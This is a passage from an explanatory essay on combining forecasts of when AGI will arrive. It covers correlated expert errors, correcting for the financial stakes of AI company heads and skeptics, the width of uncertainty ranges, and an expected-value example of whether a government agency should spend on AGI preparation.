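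Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for J experts whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another:

equivalent number of independent experts = J ÷ [1 + (J − 1) × ρ]

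Five experts with a correlation of 0.8 count as 5 ÷ 4.2 = 1.2 independent experts. Even a thousand such experts would count as only 1.25. If we roughly treat the five company heads as 1.2 speakers, the probability rises to about 45% instead of 97%.

The 0.8 is a guess, but it falls within the range of correlations found among experts. Broomell and Budescu collected correlations between experts' forecasts, which were 0.60 for magazine staff predicting their own sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. The correlation between experts' errors is somewhat lower, because experts also agree when they are right. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found the same sharply shrinking gains from adding professional economic forecasters to an average.

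There is an argument for going the other way. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) showed that when we know the starting probability, we can do better by averaging the experts' forecasts and then moving the average further from that starting point. This makes sense if each expert has different evidence, and company heads do each see their own unreleased models. But they also share a financial stake, and moving the average further would magnify any bias that stake creates, so the correction for bias has to come first.

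#### Applying common error to one side only

If everyone tends to expect AGI too early, the outsiders' 12-year forecast should be lengthened too. Suppose this shared error is a factor of 1.4, on top of the factor of 2 for the insider's financial stake. Multiplying both forecasts by 1.4 raises the combined wait from 8.5 to 11.9 years, while multiplying only the insider's raises it to 10.

For AI, the common error may be in the opposite direction. Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all predicted slower progress than occurred. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. If a common factor of 0.7 applied to both sides, the combined wait would be 5.9 years.

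Outsiders haven't always underestimated AI progress, though. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right on one other benchmark and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Benchmarks also leave out most of what makes AGI hard to forecast, so it seems best to try common factors above and below 1 without relying on any of them.

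#### Using Musk's record for every speaker

Musk's missed dates are the best documented, so people use them to discount everyone's forecasts. Ban and Mansour (2018), in *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, tested how much it helps to correct each forecaster individually, using stock analysts' profit forecasts from 2010 to 2016. They subtracted each analyst's average past error on each company. This alone made the combined forecast 15% more accurate for S&P 500 companies and 22% more accurate for NASDAQ-100 companies. Giving more weight to the more skillful analysts, without correcting bias, improved accuracy by only 3% and 5%, respectively.

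These individual corrections did much better than one general correction for all analysts or a single correction for each analyst across all companies. By analogy, Musk's record on cars is the right basis for correcting his car forecasts, but his record on AI is a better basis for correcting his AI forecasts. His AI dates have slipped by about 0.6 years per year, which implies a stretch factor of 2.5 if that continues. Hassabis's and Legg's dates have hardly moved, which gives no reason to stretch them, though it doesn't show that they are right.

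Ban and Mansour had at least six years of quarterly results to work from. Nobody has a comparable record for the heads of AI companies, so a correction for any one of them has to be rough.

#### Ignoring skeptics' stakes

Suppose a software executive, who would lose sales if customers expected AGI soon, predicts AGI in 30 years. If we think the stake raised an honest estimate of 20 years by half, the stretch factor is 20/30, or about 0.67. If we doubled the AI company's three years but left the 30 uncorrected, the combined estimate would be biased towards late dates. The same applies to skeptics with reputations to protect, although it is harder to estimate a factor for reputation than for lost sales.

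#### Leaving the range too narrow

The inputs can't support an answer as precise as 8.5 years. Lifland and colleagues have a detailed model of AI progress, but in August 2026 even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. By their reading of METR's estimate, AI was speeding up progress by that much in November.

The panel's answers give a starting point for the width of the range. Its experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it arrives before 2100. Those dates imply an 80% range from roughly a third of the median wait to three times it. Uncertainty about the stake bias and the weights should widen that range. A factor of 4 either way seems reasonable, which gives a range of about 2 to 34 years around the 8.5-year estimate.

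### Preparing for a date that is probably too early

Suppose a government agency can spend $10 million now on plans for AGI. If AGI arrives within three years, the plans will save $100 million. If it arrives later, they will be out of date and worth nothing. The agency should spend the money if

chance of AGI within three years × $100 million > $10 million

so it needs a chance of only 10%. It doesn't need to believe that AGI within three years is likely.

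The table shows the chance for three of the combined waits, assuming that the possible waits follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

| Combined wait | 80% range: a factor of 4 either way | 80% range: a factor of 2 either way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.8 years | 22% | 6% |
| 8.5 years | 17% | 3% |
| 12 years | 10% | 0.5% |

With the wider range and a combined wait of 8.5 years, the plans save $17 million on average and cost $10 million. If the agency multiplies the insider's predicted wait by 4, which removes the insider's influence completely, it still breaks even. With the narrower range, the agency wouldn't prepare in any of the three cases. So the width of the range can change the agency's decision even when the size of the discount doesn't.

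The yes-or-no example works the same way. If an agency faces the same costs for AGI by 2030, it should prepare whether the probability is 20%, 23% or 40%, so it doesn't need to decide how far to trust the company head. If the plans cost $30 million, it should prepare only if the probability is 40%, so the company head's reliability is worth investigating.

This calculation favors preparation because the plans cost much less than the loss they would prevent. It leaves out the option of waiting a year to learn more, which is valuable if the plans could still be ready in time. The same calculation weighs against acting on an early date when a mistake would be expensive. Someone who stops saving for retirement because a company head expects AGI in 2029 gains a little spending money if the forecast is right and may be poor in old age if it is wrong, so even a 40% chance that it is right would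 be far too low to justify stopping.
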